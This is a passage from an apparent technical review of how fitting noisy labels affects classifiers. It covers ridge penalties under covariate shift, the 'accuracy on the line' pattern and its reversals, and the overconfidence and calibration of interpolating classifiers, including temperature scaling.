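In the worked example, a total regularisation of about 5 minimises standard risk. After the thousandfold shift, the best total rises to about 12 because the tail noise matters more. Tripuraneni and colleagues find, by contrast, that the best penalty for an infinitely wide model does not depend on the shift, as long as the total variance of the inputs stays the same.

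The difference comes from where the signal lies. If the true weights are random with equal variance in every direction and the noise is normally distributed, ridge regression with the right penalty returns the posterior mean of the weights. This minimises the expected squared error in every direction, so reweighting the directions doesn't change the best penalty. In the worked example, the signal lies only in the head, but ridge regression applies the same penalty to directions with and without signal, so the best penalty can depend on how the directions are weighted.

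*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) determines when the best ridge penalty is positive or negative under covariate shift. The best penalty is always positive when there are fewer features than examples. When there are more features than examples, it is still positive if the target inputs vary equally in all directions, but it can be negative if the training inputs vary equally in all directions and the target inputs vary mostly along the true weights.

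The best penalty can be negative because an interpolator with many features shrinks the signal. If the new inputs vary mainly along the true weights, the missing signal causes most of the error, and noise in other directions adds little. A negative penalty then helps by cancelling some of the shrinkage, provided the label noise is low enough. A shift can therefore make more regularisation desirable if the new variance falls on fitted noise, or less if it falls on shrunken signal.

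Patil and colleagues also prove that, with the best ridge penalty for the target distribution, target risk never falls as the number of features per example rises. More training data therefore cannot raise the target risk of a ridge model tuned this way, although it can for the interpolator in the worked example. Choosing that penalty requires some knowledge of the target distribution, such as a labelled sample from it.

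Their theorems do not require the true function to be linear, but they assume that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples and that every source variance stays above a fixed positive level. The second assumption excludes the ever-smaller tail variances that benign overfitting usually relies on.

### Interpolating some target data as well

*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) proposes a method for when a few labelled examples from the target distribution are available. It first finds the minimum-norm interpolator of the source data. Then, among all weight vectors that fit the target examples exactly, it chooses the one closest to the source interpolator. The chosen vector differs from the source interpolator only in directions spanned by the target inputs.

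This method always adds some fitted noise from the source compared with interpolating the target examples alone, but it can recover signal that the target examples miss. Kim and colleagues bound both effects when each data set on its own allows benign overfitting, assuming that the target variance is at most a constant multiple of the source variance in every direction. They also describe a "free-lunch" shift, in which the source covariance is α times the target covariance, with α above 1. Larger source inputs with the same label noise determine the weights more precisely, so the added error from noise falls by a factor of α while the signal error stays the same.

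In simulations with 25 target examples and 75 examples from each of three sources, transfer often beat interpolation of the target data alone. But when the sources varied in different directions from the target, one of the three made predictions worse. Cross-validation on the target examples identified and excluded this source.

The shift in the worked example is the opposite of a free-lunch shift, because the target tail varies a thousand times as much as the source tail. Fitting 100 target examples would correct the source weights in only 100 of about 100,000 directions, so 99.9 per cent of the fitted noise would remain. Target risk would stay near 1, compared with about 0.83 for an interpolator trained on the 100 target examples alone.

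## Noisy labels and the link between accuracy before and after a shift

In experiments across many models and kinds of data, the model that is more accurate on the training distribution is usually also more accurate after the distribution changes, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Theorems about covariate shift describe only possible effects, so these experiments may matter more to someone choosing between two models. If the pattern always held, average test error would be enough to choose the best model for shifted data. But fitting noisy labels can reverse it, at least under some conditions.

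### The pattern across thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules and random forests to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from a shifted distribution. They plotted one accuracy against the other on the probit scale, which converts 84 per cent to 1 and 97.7 per cent to 2, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

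| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later reproduction of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A later reproduction of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

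Models usually lost accuracy after the shift, but the loss was predictable from their accuracy before it. Changing a model's size, penalty, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line relating the two accuracies rather than off it. This supports the harmless-interpolation view, because if fitting the last few labels did damage that appeared only after a shift, models that stopped training early should have been above the line. But Miller and colleagues did not vary the amount of label noise.

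A high R² also depends on how widely the models differ. If the shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale and centre on 85 per cent, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points around the line, which is precise enough for most purposes. With an R² of 0.44, the typical error is about 9 points.

Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.44 when they added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images. When the added noise had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This fits the covariance-based theory of the previous section, in which extra variance does the most damage in directions in which the training data hardly varied. Another exception was a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. Models that were 95 per cent accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing,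 to about 95 per cent at a new one.

### Why a shift unrelated to the model preserves the trend

A simple calculation by Miller and colleagues explains how a line can arise. Two classes have centres at opposite points, with equal noise in every direction. The shift rescales the centres and the noise, and moves the centres by a fixed distance in a random direction. On the probit scale, the accuracy of any linear classifier becomes

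```
accuracy after = slope × accuracy before + offset × cos(angle)
```

The slope is the rescaling of the centres divided by the rescaling of the noise. The offset is the distance moved divided by the new standard deviation of the noise, and the angle is between the direction of movement and the classifier's weights. In 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights, so the cosine is typically about 0.003 and the last term is negligible. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 90 per cent falls to 81.5 per cent, and one of 95 per cent falls to 87.5 per cent.

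The calculation holds even if the classifier learned from noisy labels, but it assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the weights. If the offset is 0.5 and the centres move directly against the weights of the second classifier, its accuracy falls to about 74 per cent instead of 87.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues note that the relation between accuracy before and after the shift can be highly nonlinear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

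### How fitted noise can reverse the trend

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study shifts that do go against the weights. Their inputs have a few signal features, which determine the true label, and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so a classifier that ignored them would be unaffected.

To fit a flipped label, a classifier must use the nuisance features, because the signal features point to the true label. A larger training set contains more flipped labels, and fitting them requires more or larger nuisance weights. The extra examples also improve the estimate of the signal weights, so accuracy on the training distribution rises while the classifier becomes more sensitive to the shift.

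The theorem has three conditions:

- Every nonzero nuisance weight has an absolute value between τ and M, with τ above zero.
- On average, weighted by the size of the weights, the shift moves the nuisance features by at least g against the signs of their weights.
- The scores of the positively classified inputs are at most c, and c is below mτg, where m is the number of nonzero nuisance weights. (The score is the weighted sum whose sign gives the predicted class.)

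If the shift in each nuisance feature also varies independently with a standard deviation of about s, the probability that it turns a positive prediction into a negative one is at least

```
1 − exp( −m (τg − c/m)² / (2 s² M²) )
```

The mean change in the score grows in proportion to m, but its random variation grows only as √m. Suppose 200 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the shift moves each by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, with s = 0.03. The score then falls by about 5, give or take 0.04, so nearly every input with a positive score below 5 changes class. If the shift moved the features in directions unrelated to the signs of their weights, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.35.

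Sanyal and colleagues extend the result to cases where only some inputs are close enough to the boundary, and the share of such inputs then limits the damage. They also prove that noise can produce large nuisance weights in the minimum-norm interpolator, but this proof bounds only the largest nuisance weight, while the theorem requires all the nonzero ones to be large. The evidence linking the two results therefore comes partly from simulations.

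The previous section's regression example has a similar reversal, since more training data lowered the interpolator's standard risk but raised its target risk.

### Experiments with added label noise

Sanyal and colleagues first simulated a problem with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20 per cent of the training labels. They trained logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, then moved each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its fitted weight. With clean labels, more training data improved accuracy both before and after the shift. With noisy labels, more data improved accuracy before the shift but reduced it afterwards. Stronger penalties raised both accuracies, but at every penalty strength, larger noisy data sets still gave lower accuracy after the shift.

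This shift was designed to hurt the trained classifier. When the researchers varied its direction, they found a negative correlation only if the angle between the shift and the most harmful direction was below about 45 degrees. As the angle approached 90 degrees, the usual positive correlation returned. In 299 dimensions, a random direction is usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to the most harmful one, so a shift unrelated to the weights would almost never produce the negative correlation. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact right angles are unlikely and that a slight alignment is enough. Under their theorem, a slight alignment can be enough if there are enough nuisance weights, but in their simulation the negative correlation appeared only with much closer alignment.

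Natural shifts can align with a model's weights through spurious features. If a model has learned to rely on a feature that is correlated with the label in training, a change in that correlation pushes its predictions in a consistent direction. Both of Sanyal and colleagues' image experiments use such features.

In the first, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the digit's colour was correlated with the label. The researchers varied the noise rate and trained networks between 16 and 2,048 units wide until they fitted every label. They then tested the networks on data with a weaker link between colour and label. Accuracy before and after this shift was positively correlated at low noise rates and negatively correlated at high ones. Memorisation of the noisy labels may not be the only reason for this change. If the colour follows the recorded label, flipping labels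 also makes the digit's shape a less reliable guide to that label than its colour, which would make any model more likely to use the colour.

The second experiment separates these explanations better. It used about 400 pretrained networks, fine-tuned to classify satellite images. In 90 per cent of the training images, the region of the world matched the label according to a fixed pairing, and the shifted test set contained later images without this pairing. The researchers applied label noise with probability 0.5:

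| Training labels | Networks fit every label | Correlation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The last two rows have the same noise and spurious feature, which suggests that interpolation causes the difference between them. The comparison is imperfect because the networks that did not interpolate were also narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped earlier. When the researchers kept the noise but removed the pairing of regions and labels, the correlation was close to zero. In these data, a full reversal therefore required noise, interpolation and a spurious feature.

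This is good evidence for the fitted-noise view, but the results do not establish that ordinary annotation errors reverse the trend. Sanyal and colleagues added the noise themselves in all their experiments, and a noise probability of 0.5 is far above the 9 per cent of wrong labels in the human-labelled version of CIFAR-10 described earlier.

### Whether the usual benchmarks include harmful shifts

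Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on the line might be common only because the standard tests leave out the shifts that would break it. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. The main requirement, described in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the relation between the spurious features and the label must reverse or become much weaker after the shift.

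Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), for example, describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from chest X-rays that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would also score well on a test set from another hospital with the same practice. But the model is supposed to help patients who have not yet been diagnosed, and they have no tube.

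Most of the data sets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited still showed accuracy on the line. They conclude that these data sets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features, and recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Their objection is sound, but it does not make the shifts in these data sets unrealistic. Someone who kept only the benchmarks without accuracy on the line would overestimate how often average accuracy is misleading.

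### Reversals hidden inside an average

A positive trend over a whole test set can also conceal a negative one in a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for such parts in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method, OODSelect, takes many trained models and looks for a subset of the shifted examples on which the models that are better on the training distribution do worse. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

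| Task | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Tumours in tissue, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. The positive trend therefore came from the other 16,433. Models that improved overall became worse for patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

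A search among so many examples could find a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation stayed negative even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets still showed the strong positive trend. On the examples that models misclassified most often, the correlation was near zero, so the subsets with a negative correlation were not simply hard or mislabelled cases.

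The experiments did not vary the noise in the training labels, so these results concern hidden failures in general more than fitted noise. Finding a reversed subset does not mean that a real shift will consist mainly of such cases, but a hospital that treated many of these patients could make the wrong choice by following the overall trend.

### Robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Accuracy under attack shows a similar pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 adversarially robust models in *OODRobustBench* and found that, for many shifts, accuracy under attack on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy under attack on shifted data. Noise was again an exception. With added pixel noise, one training method lost 46 percentage points of accuracy under attack, compared with an average loss of 9.

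Adversarial training can move models off the usual line relating accuracy before and after a shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarially trained networks rely more on image backgrounds. These networks lost accuracy in proportion to their ordinary accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, but lost more than that on photographs of household objects in unusual settings, where backgrounds are a poor guide to the object.

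Two studies find a weaker relation between accuracy and how well a model detects unfamiliar kinds of input, which is a different task from classifying shifted inputs correctly. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ImageNet models and found that detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, then declined very slightly at higher accuracies. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared methods for training on noisy labels. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels corrupted, several methods had similar accuracy but differed widely in detection.

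### How common reversals are and how to detect them

Reversals seem to be uncommon in whole data sets. Sanyal and colleagues cite two earlier studies (Wenzel and others, 2022; Teney and others, 2023) which suggest that the positive trend holds in most data sets but not all. Reversals within large subsets may be much more common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found some in every data set they list, though the smallest of these subsets covered only 6 per cent of the examples.

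The basic test is to train models that differ in size, penalty and stopping time, then measure their accuracy on a labelled sample of shifted data. Twenty independently trained models can reveal a strong reversal, since a measured correlation of −0.6 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.82 to −0.21. A correlation near zero would have an interval of about ±0.44, so detecting a weak trend requires many more models. In two of their data sets, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues needed 610 to 1,010 models before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1 per cent.

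A tester can check whether fitted noise causes the negative trend by plotting the models that fit every training label separately from those that do not, as in the satellite experiment. The tester can also correct a sample of the labels or flip more of them. If the trend is negative only among models that fit every label, and becomes positive with cleaner labels, noise is the likely cause. If it stays negative with clean labels, a spurious feature is a better explanation.

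The tester should repeat the comparison within known groups, such as patients with the same condition, and choose a measure that suits the data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tables of data, also uses a score that gives every class equal weight, because ordinary accuracy can miss changes in rare classes.

Without labels for the shifted data, a tester can still measure how often pairs of models agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) links a linear trend in agreement to a linear trend in accuracy. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the models may have learned the same spurious feature, because they can then agree on the same wrong answers. For a linear classifier, the tester can also use unlabelled inputs to measure how far the shift moves the average score. If the shift affects only nuisance features, the tester can compare that movement with the scores of ordinary inputs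 to estimate how many predictions will change. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, a similar calculation came very close to the actual error after the shift.

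## Overconfidence in classifiers that fit their training labels

Most classifiers output a probability for the class they predict, and people use it to make decisions, such as which scans a doctor should check. These probabilities can be far too high even when the overfitting is benign, because accuracy depends only on which class the model predicts.

### Why confidence keeps rising after the labels fit

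A logistic classifier computes its probabilities from a score, the weighted sum of an input's features. If the score has absolute value s, the probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 50 per cent when s is 0, 90 per cent when s is 2.2 and 99.3 per cent when s is 5. Training minimises the log loss (also called logistic loss), minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded label.

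Suppose a logistic regression model fits every training label. Doubling all its weights doubles every score, which raises the probability the model assigns to each training label and lowers the training loss. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, does not move. No finite set of weights therefore minimises the loss. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the weight vector grows without limit under gradient descent, while its direction converges to the one with the largest margin. In linear regression, gradient descent instead converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, which has a finite length.

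The score grows slowly because a correctly classified example with score s changes the weights by an amount roughly proportional to e^(−s). In the simplest case, the score grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps. If it reaches 7 after 1,000 steps, it reaches 14 after about a million.

### A worked case with 10 per cent label noise

Suppose 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, both in the training data and in later use. A classifier fits every training label, but its predictions on fresh inputs are the best possible, so the overfitting is benign. They match the recorded labels 90 per cent of the time. If every score has the same absolute value s, the average log loss on fresh data is

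```
0.9 ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^s)  =  ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.1 s
```

| Score s | Stated confidence | Actually right | Training log loss | Log loss on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 90% | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90% | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90% | 0.00005 | 1.000 |
| 50 | above 99.999% | 90% | practically 0 | 5.000 |

As training continues, the classifier moves down the table. The training loss falls with each row, but the loss on fresh data is lowest at a score of 2.2 and then grows without limit, because each mislabelled fresh example adds about s to the total. From a score of about 7, the classifier has a higher log loss on fresh data than a model that always predicts a probability of 50 per cent. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this, since the error rate is 10 per cent throughout.

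When a classifier's stated confidence is close to 100 per cent, its overconfidence nearly equals its error rate. If the labels are clean and the overfitting is benign, the error rate goes to zero, and so does overconfidence. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, no classifier can have an error rate below 10 per cent, so a fully confident one is overconfident by at least 10 points, however much data it has.

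The loss function matters as well as the noise. If the classes are coded as 0 and 1 and the model minimises squared error instead, the best prediction is the probability of class 1. An interpolator whose excess squared error goes to zero must approach that probability, here 0.1 or 0.9, at almost every new input, even though it returns exactly 0 or 1 at the training points. Benign overfitting in regression therefore implies good probabilities, but researchers usually call overfitting in classification benign because of the error rate alone, which does not depend on the size of the scores.

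### How to measure calibration

The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), whose paper *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made the problem widely known, sort test predictions into 15 groups by stated confidence and compute

```
ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|
```

If a model averages 95 per cent confidence and 90 per cent accuracy on 600 predictions, and 70 per cent confidence and 68 per cent accuracy on the other 400, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.8 percentage points.

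A low ECE does not make the probabilities useful. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) point out in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* that a classifier that always states 50 per cent for two equally common classes is perfectly calibrated. Wu and colleagues use a stricter measure, the average squared difference between the stated and true probabilities for each input. It is zero only if the stated probability is right for every input, but computing it requires the true probabilities, so it can be used only in theory and simulations. In the worked case, as the scores grow, the ECE approaches 10 points and the stricter measure approaches 0.1², or 0.01.

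### Overconfidence without memorisation

To prove that logistic regression is overconfident even when it cannot memorise its labels, Bai and colleagues assume that the inputs have d independent, normally distributed features, and that the true probability of each label is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the features. Logistic regression therefore has exactly the right form. They fit it without a penalty to n examples and let n and d grow in proportion. When d/n is small, for every stated probability p between 0.5 and 1,

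```
p − actual frequency  ≈  C_p × d/n,   where C_p is positive
```

If the true weight vector has length 1, C_p is about 1.3 at p = 0.9. Predictions made with 90 per cent confidence are then right about 88.7 per cent of the time with 100 examples per feature, and about 89.9 per cent of the time with 1,000.

Most of this overconfidence arises because the fitted weight vector is too long, which makes the scores too extreme. Estimation errors are mainly perpendicular to the true weights, and adding a perpendicular error to a vector always lengthens it. The fitted vector is also slightly too large, on average, in its component along the true weights. At p = 0.9, the extra length accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap.

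The rest of the overconfidence comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Because the fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction, a group of inputs with the same fitted score will have different true scores. The curve flattens as it approaches 100 per cent, so a true score above the group's average raises the probability by less than a score equally far below the average lowers it. The average probability in the group is therefore lower than the probability at the average score.

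In classical statistics, where d stays fixed as n grows, the calibration error at a given p is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues let d grow with n, which produces a consistent bias towards overconfidence. They also show that the bias is not universal. If the true probability follows a curve designed to bend upwards just above 50 per cent, and the model uses the matching loss, the model's probabilities between 50 and 51 per cent are slightly too low.

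A test of the result used the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images of 3,072 features each. Multi-class logistic regression was fitted to the real labels, then fitted again to new labels drawn at random from the first model's probabilities. The second regression had the correct form by construction, but it was even more overconfident than the first. A wrong choice of model therefore cannot fully explain overconfidence.

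The effect in the theorem is fairly small when data are plentiful and disappears as the number of examples per feature grows. But the 10-point gap in the worked case remains, because a larger training set contains the same share of wrong labels.

### Varying the parameters while the inputs stay the same

Bai and colleagues' model has one weight per input feature, so d is both the number of parameters and the input dimension. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) argue in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* that this setting cannot separate the effect of having many parameters from the effect of high-dimensional inputs. They study random-feature classifiers, whose number of parameters can change while the data stay the same.

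Their main example has two training examples per input dimension, and its labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs 33.2 per cent of the time. They measure overconfidence among inputs with a stated probability of 75 per cent. The worst possible value is 25 points, at which the true probability averages 50 per cent and the stated probability is uninformative. The table shows what happens as they add parameters. The interpolation threshold is the smallest number of parameters with which the classifier can fit every training label.

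| Method | Test error | Calibration at a stated 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no penalty | Peaks at the interpolation threshold | Overconfident throughout, by 25 points at the threshold and less beyond it |
| Penalty that minimises test error | Lowest of the four, without a peak | Overconfident throughout, still with a peak |
| Penalty that minimises test log loss | Slightly higher | Much better, changing from over- to underconfident |
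| Bayesian average over many classifiers | About the same as in the row above | Very close to correct |

Beyond the threshold, adding parameters improves calibration. A reader might conclude the opposite from the d/n formula, but the theorem covers only models with far more examples than parameters.

This result does seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, who prove that a classifier trained to convergence is badly calibrated in every overparameterised problem of the kind they study. The results probably differ because "almost no penalty" is not the same as none. Without a penalty, the scores beyond the threshold would grow without limit. The model would then assign a probability of 75 per cent only right next to the decision boundary, where the true probability is close to 50 per cent, so the gap would stay at 25 points however many parameters the model had. The gap can shrink only if the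 weights stay finite. A small penalty keeps them finite, and wider models can then fit the labels with shorter weight vectors.

Clarté and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, in which the penalty that gives the lowest test error leaves the classifier overconfident. Choosing the penalty by test error also removes the peak in test error near the threshold but not the peak in calibration error, so someone who tuned a model by its accuracy would not notice the problem. The Bayesian average avoids it, but computing that average requires sampling from a distribution over all the weights, which can be too slow for large models.

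### Stopping before the labels fit

Training time can change calibration even when the data and the number of parameters stay the same. Wu and colleagues study logistic regression on normally distributed inputs with at least as many dimensions as training examples. The true probabilities follow a logistic model with a constant amount of noise. A linear classifier can fit every training label, although none could fit every label in the population.

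Gradient descent stops when the training loss first falls to the level that the true weights would achieve or, if the full vector of true weights is too long, the level that its most important part would achieve. One step before stopping, the fitted weight vector is at most twice as long as the vector that sets this level. As the training set grows, the log loss approaches the best possible value, and the predicted probability for each input approaches the true one. This holds for every problem of this kind, whatever the covariance of the inputs.

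If training continues indefinitely, the log loss on fresh data becomes infinite, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant that depends on the strength of the signal. The error rate can still approach the best possible value, so overfitting can be benign as measured by the error rate while the classifier is poorly calibrated. Wu and colleagues prove that good log loss guarantees good calibration, which in turn guarantees a good error rate, but neither guarantee works in reverse.

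Early stopping sometimes improves accuracy too. Wu and colleagues construct problems with a few useful directions and somewhat more dimensions than training examples. In these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least a constant divided by √(ln n), up to a factor that depends on the required certainty, where n is the number of training examples. Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only a polynomial number of examples to reach a small excess error. On other data, the maximum-margin classifier overfits benignly, and stopping early then mainly improves the predicted probabilities.

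The stopping rule depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so in practice one would choose the stopping time with held-out data. An explicit penalty on squared weights has a similar effect to early stopping. If the penalty strength is the inverse of the training time (step size times number of steps), the penalized and early-stopped weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4.

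These theorems support the view that fitting the noise, rather than overparameterisation itself, causes overconfidence. The early-stopped classifier has the same number of parameters as the converged one and is trained on the same data, but its training loss is as high as that of the true weights, so it cannot have fitted the noise closely.

### Calibration of image classifiers since 2017

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were much more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the network Wide ResNet 32 had an average confidence of 87 per cent and an accuracy of 72 per cent, so it was overconfident by 15 points. The largest possible gap at that accuracy was 28 points, which would have required 100 per cent confidence in every prediction.

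Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, and so did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the value that gave the best accuracy. In another experiment, a 110-layer network's log loss on test images rose late in training while its error rate fell from 29 to 27 per cent. Wenger and colleagues trained a much simpler network on handwritten digits, and its ECE also rose after 20 epochs while its test error continued to fall.

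Guo and colleagues suggest that networks enlarge their scores after fitting the labels, which would explain this result, but they say they cannot claim causality. Because they did not vary the label noise, their results cannot separate overconfidence due to wrong labels from overconfidence due to ordinary mistakes on hard images.

In later networks, higher accuracy no longer implied more overconfidence. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, two accurate designs that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Within most families of models, larger versions were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images, but the differences between families mattered more. Pretraining one ResNet on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million left its ECE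 at 1.85 per cent after a simple correction for average confidence.

Networks that Minderer and colleagues describe as pretrained with noisy labels, taken from social media hashtags, were worse calibrated at a given accuracy than ResNets pretrained on ordinary labelled images. Networks pretrained without any labels were also worse calibrated, which suggests that something other than label noise may be responsible.

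Small differences in ECE can also be artefacts of the measurement. Sorting predictions into groups hides some calibration errors, because errors of opposite sign within a group cancel. If the groups contain few predictions, their measured accuracy fluctuates by chance, which adds spurious error. This second bias is larger for less accurate models. For one family of networks, Minderer and colleagues found that whether ECE rose or fell as the error rate increased depended only on the number of groups.

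How much calibration matters depends on the use. Minderer and colleagues compared two models for a system that can decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, when its confidence is low. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, and the other's ECE was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model incurred a lower total penalty unless the system declined more than about 70 per cent of cases.

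### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence after training by dividing every score by the same number T, called the temperature. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence. Dividing by T does not change which class has the highest score, so every prediction stays the same.

In the worked case, dividing the classifier's score of 10 by a temperature of about 4.6 lowers its confidence to 90 per cent and its log loss from 1.000 to 0.325. The classifier still reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. A classifier can therefore fit noisy labels and be well calibrated, at least when the noise is the same everywhere.

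Choosing the temperature T requires held-out data. The classifier matches every training label, so the best T on the training data would be close to zero, making the classifier even more confident.

Guo and colleagues chose T by minimising log loss on a validation set. The effect on ECE was large:

| Test data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
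| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 32 | 15.0% | 2.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet 152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| News articles, 20 topics | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections, with a separate factor for each class or a full matrix of factors, did no better on most of the image data. The matrix version often did much worse because it overfitted the validation set. The success of a single factor suggests that most of the miscalibration in these networks comes from the scale of the logits, as we would expect if growing weights caused it.

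Clarté and colleagues found the same in their theoretical model. After temperature scaling, the calibration error at a stated confidence of 75 per cent was around 0.1 per cent, and the peak at the interpolation threshold disappeared. The penalty that minimised test error then also gave very good calibration, so choosing a penalty no longer meant trading accuracy against calibration. The Laplace approximation, another correction that lowers confidence, was unreliable and made some classifiers underconfident.

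Temperature scaling cannot restore information that the scores do not contain. Suppose half the inputs have correct labels and the other half have 20 per cent wrong labels, but the classifier gives all of them the same score. The best temperature sets the confidence at 90 per cent for every input. The ECE is then zero, even though the predictions are right 100 per cent of the time in the first half and 80 per cent in the second. The log loss is 0.325, compared with 0.250 for a model that assigned 100 per cent confidence to the first half and 80 per cent to the second.

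### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) build a training method on this distinction in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. They split log loss into two parts:

```
log loss = calibration error + refinement error
```

Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible remapping of the stated probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, and it depends on how well the scores separate the classes. In the worked case with a score of 10, the loss of 1.000 consists of 0.675 calibration error and 0.325 refinement error.

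Calibration error and refinement error usually reach their minimum at different times. When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, refinement kept improving after calibration had begun to deteriorate. Stopping at the lowest validation loss, as is usual, is therefore a compromise that is best for neither. Since temperature scaling can remove most of the calibration error later, they recommend stopping when the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then applying the final temperature.

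The experiments compared the two stopping rules on three image data sets with two types of network, training each network ten times per data set. With temperature scaling applied after both rules, the new rule generally gave a lower test loss. In a collection of tabular data sets, it also helped on most of the 65 with at least 10,000 examples. The results were less clear on small data sets, partly because a small validation set makes the estimate of refinement error noisy.

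A theoretical analysis of logistic regression varies the penalty strength instead of the training time. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error is usually lowest at a stronger penalty than refinement error. When only a few of many features are informative, the order reverses. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the final loss by up to 25 per cent, though the reduction was 2 per cent in one typical example.

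This advice differs from Wu and colleagues' result, which relies on early stopping to produce good probabilities directly, but the two are compatible, and neither paper recommends training to convergence. Early stopping keeps the weight vector short, but temperature scaling can do the same after training, so the vector's length is a poor reason to stop. A better reason is that further training would worsen the vector's direction, which temperature scaling cannot correct.

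Berta and colleagues also note that overconfidence mainly affects models trained on the same examples many times. Models pretrained in a single pass over a large data set are often well calibrated, but fine-tuning can make them overconfident again.

### Whether the correction survives a shift

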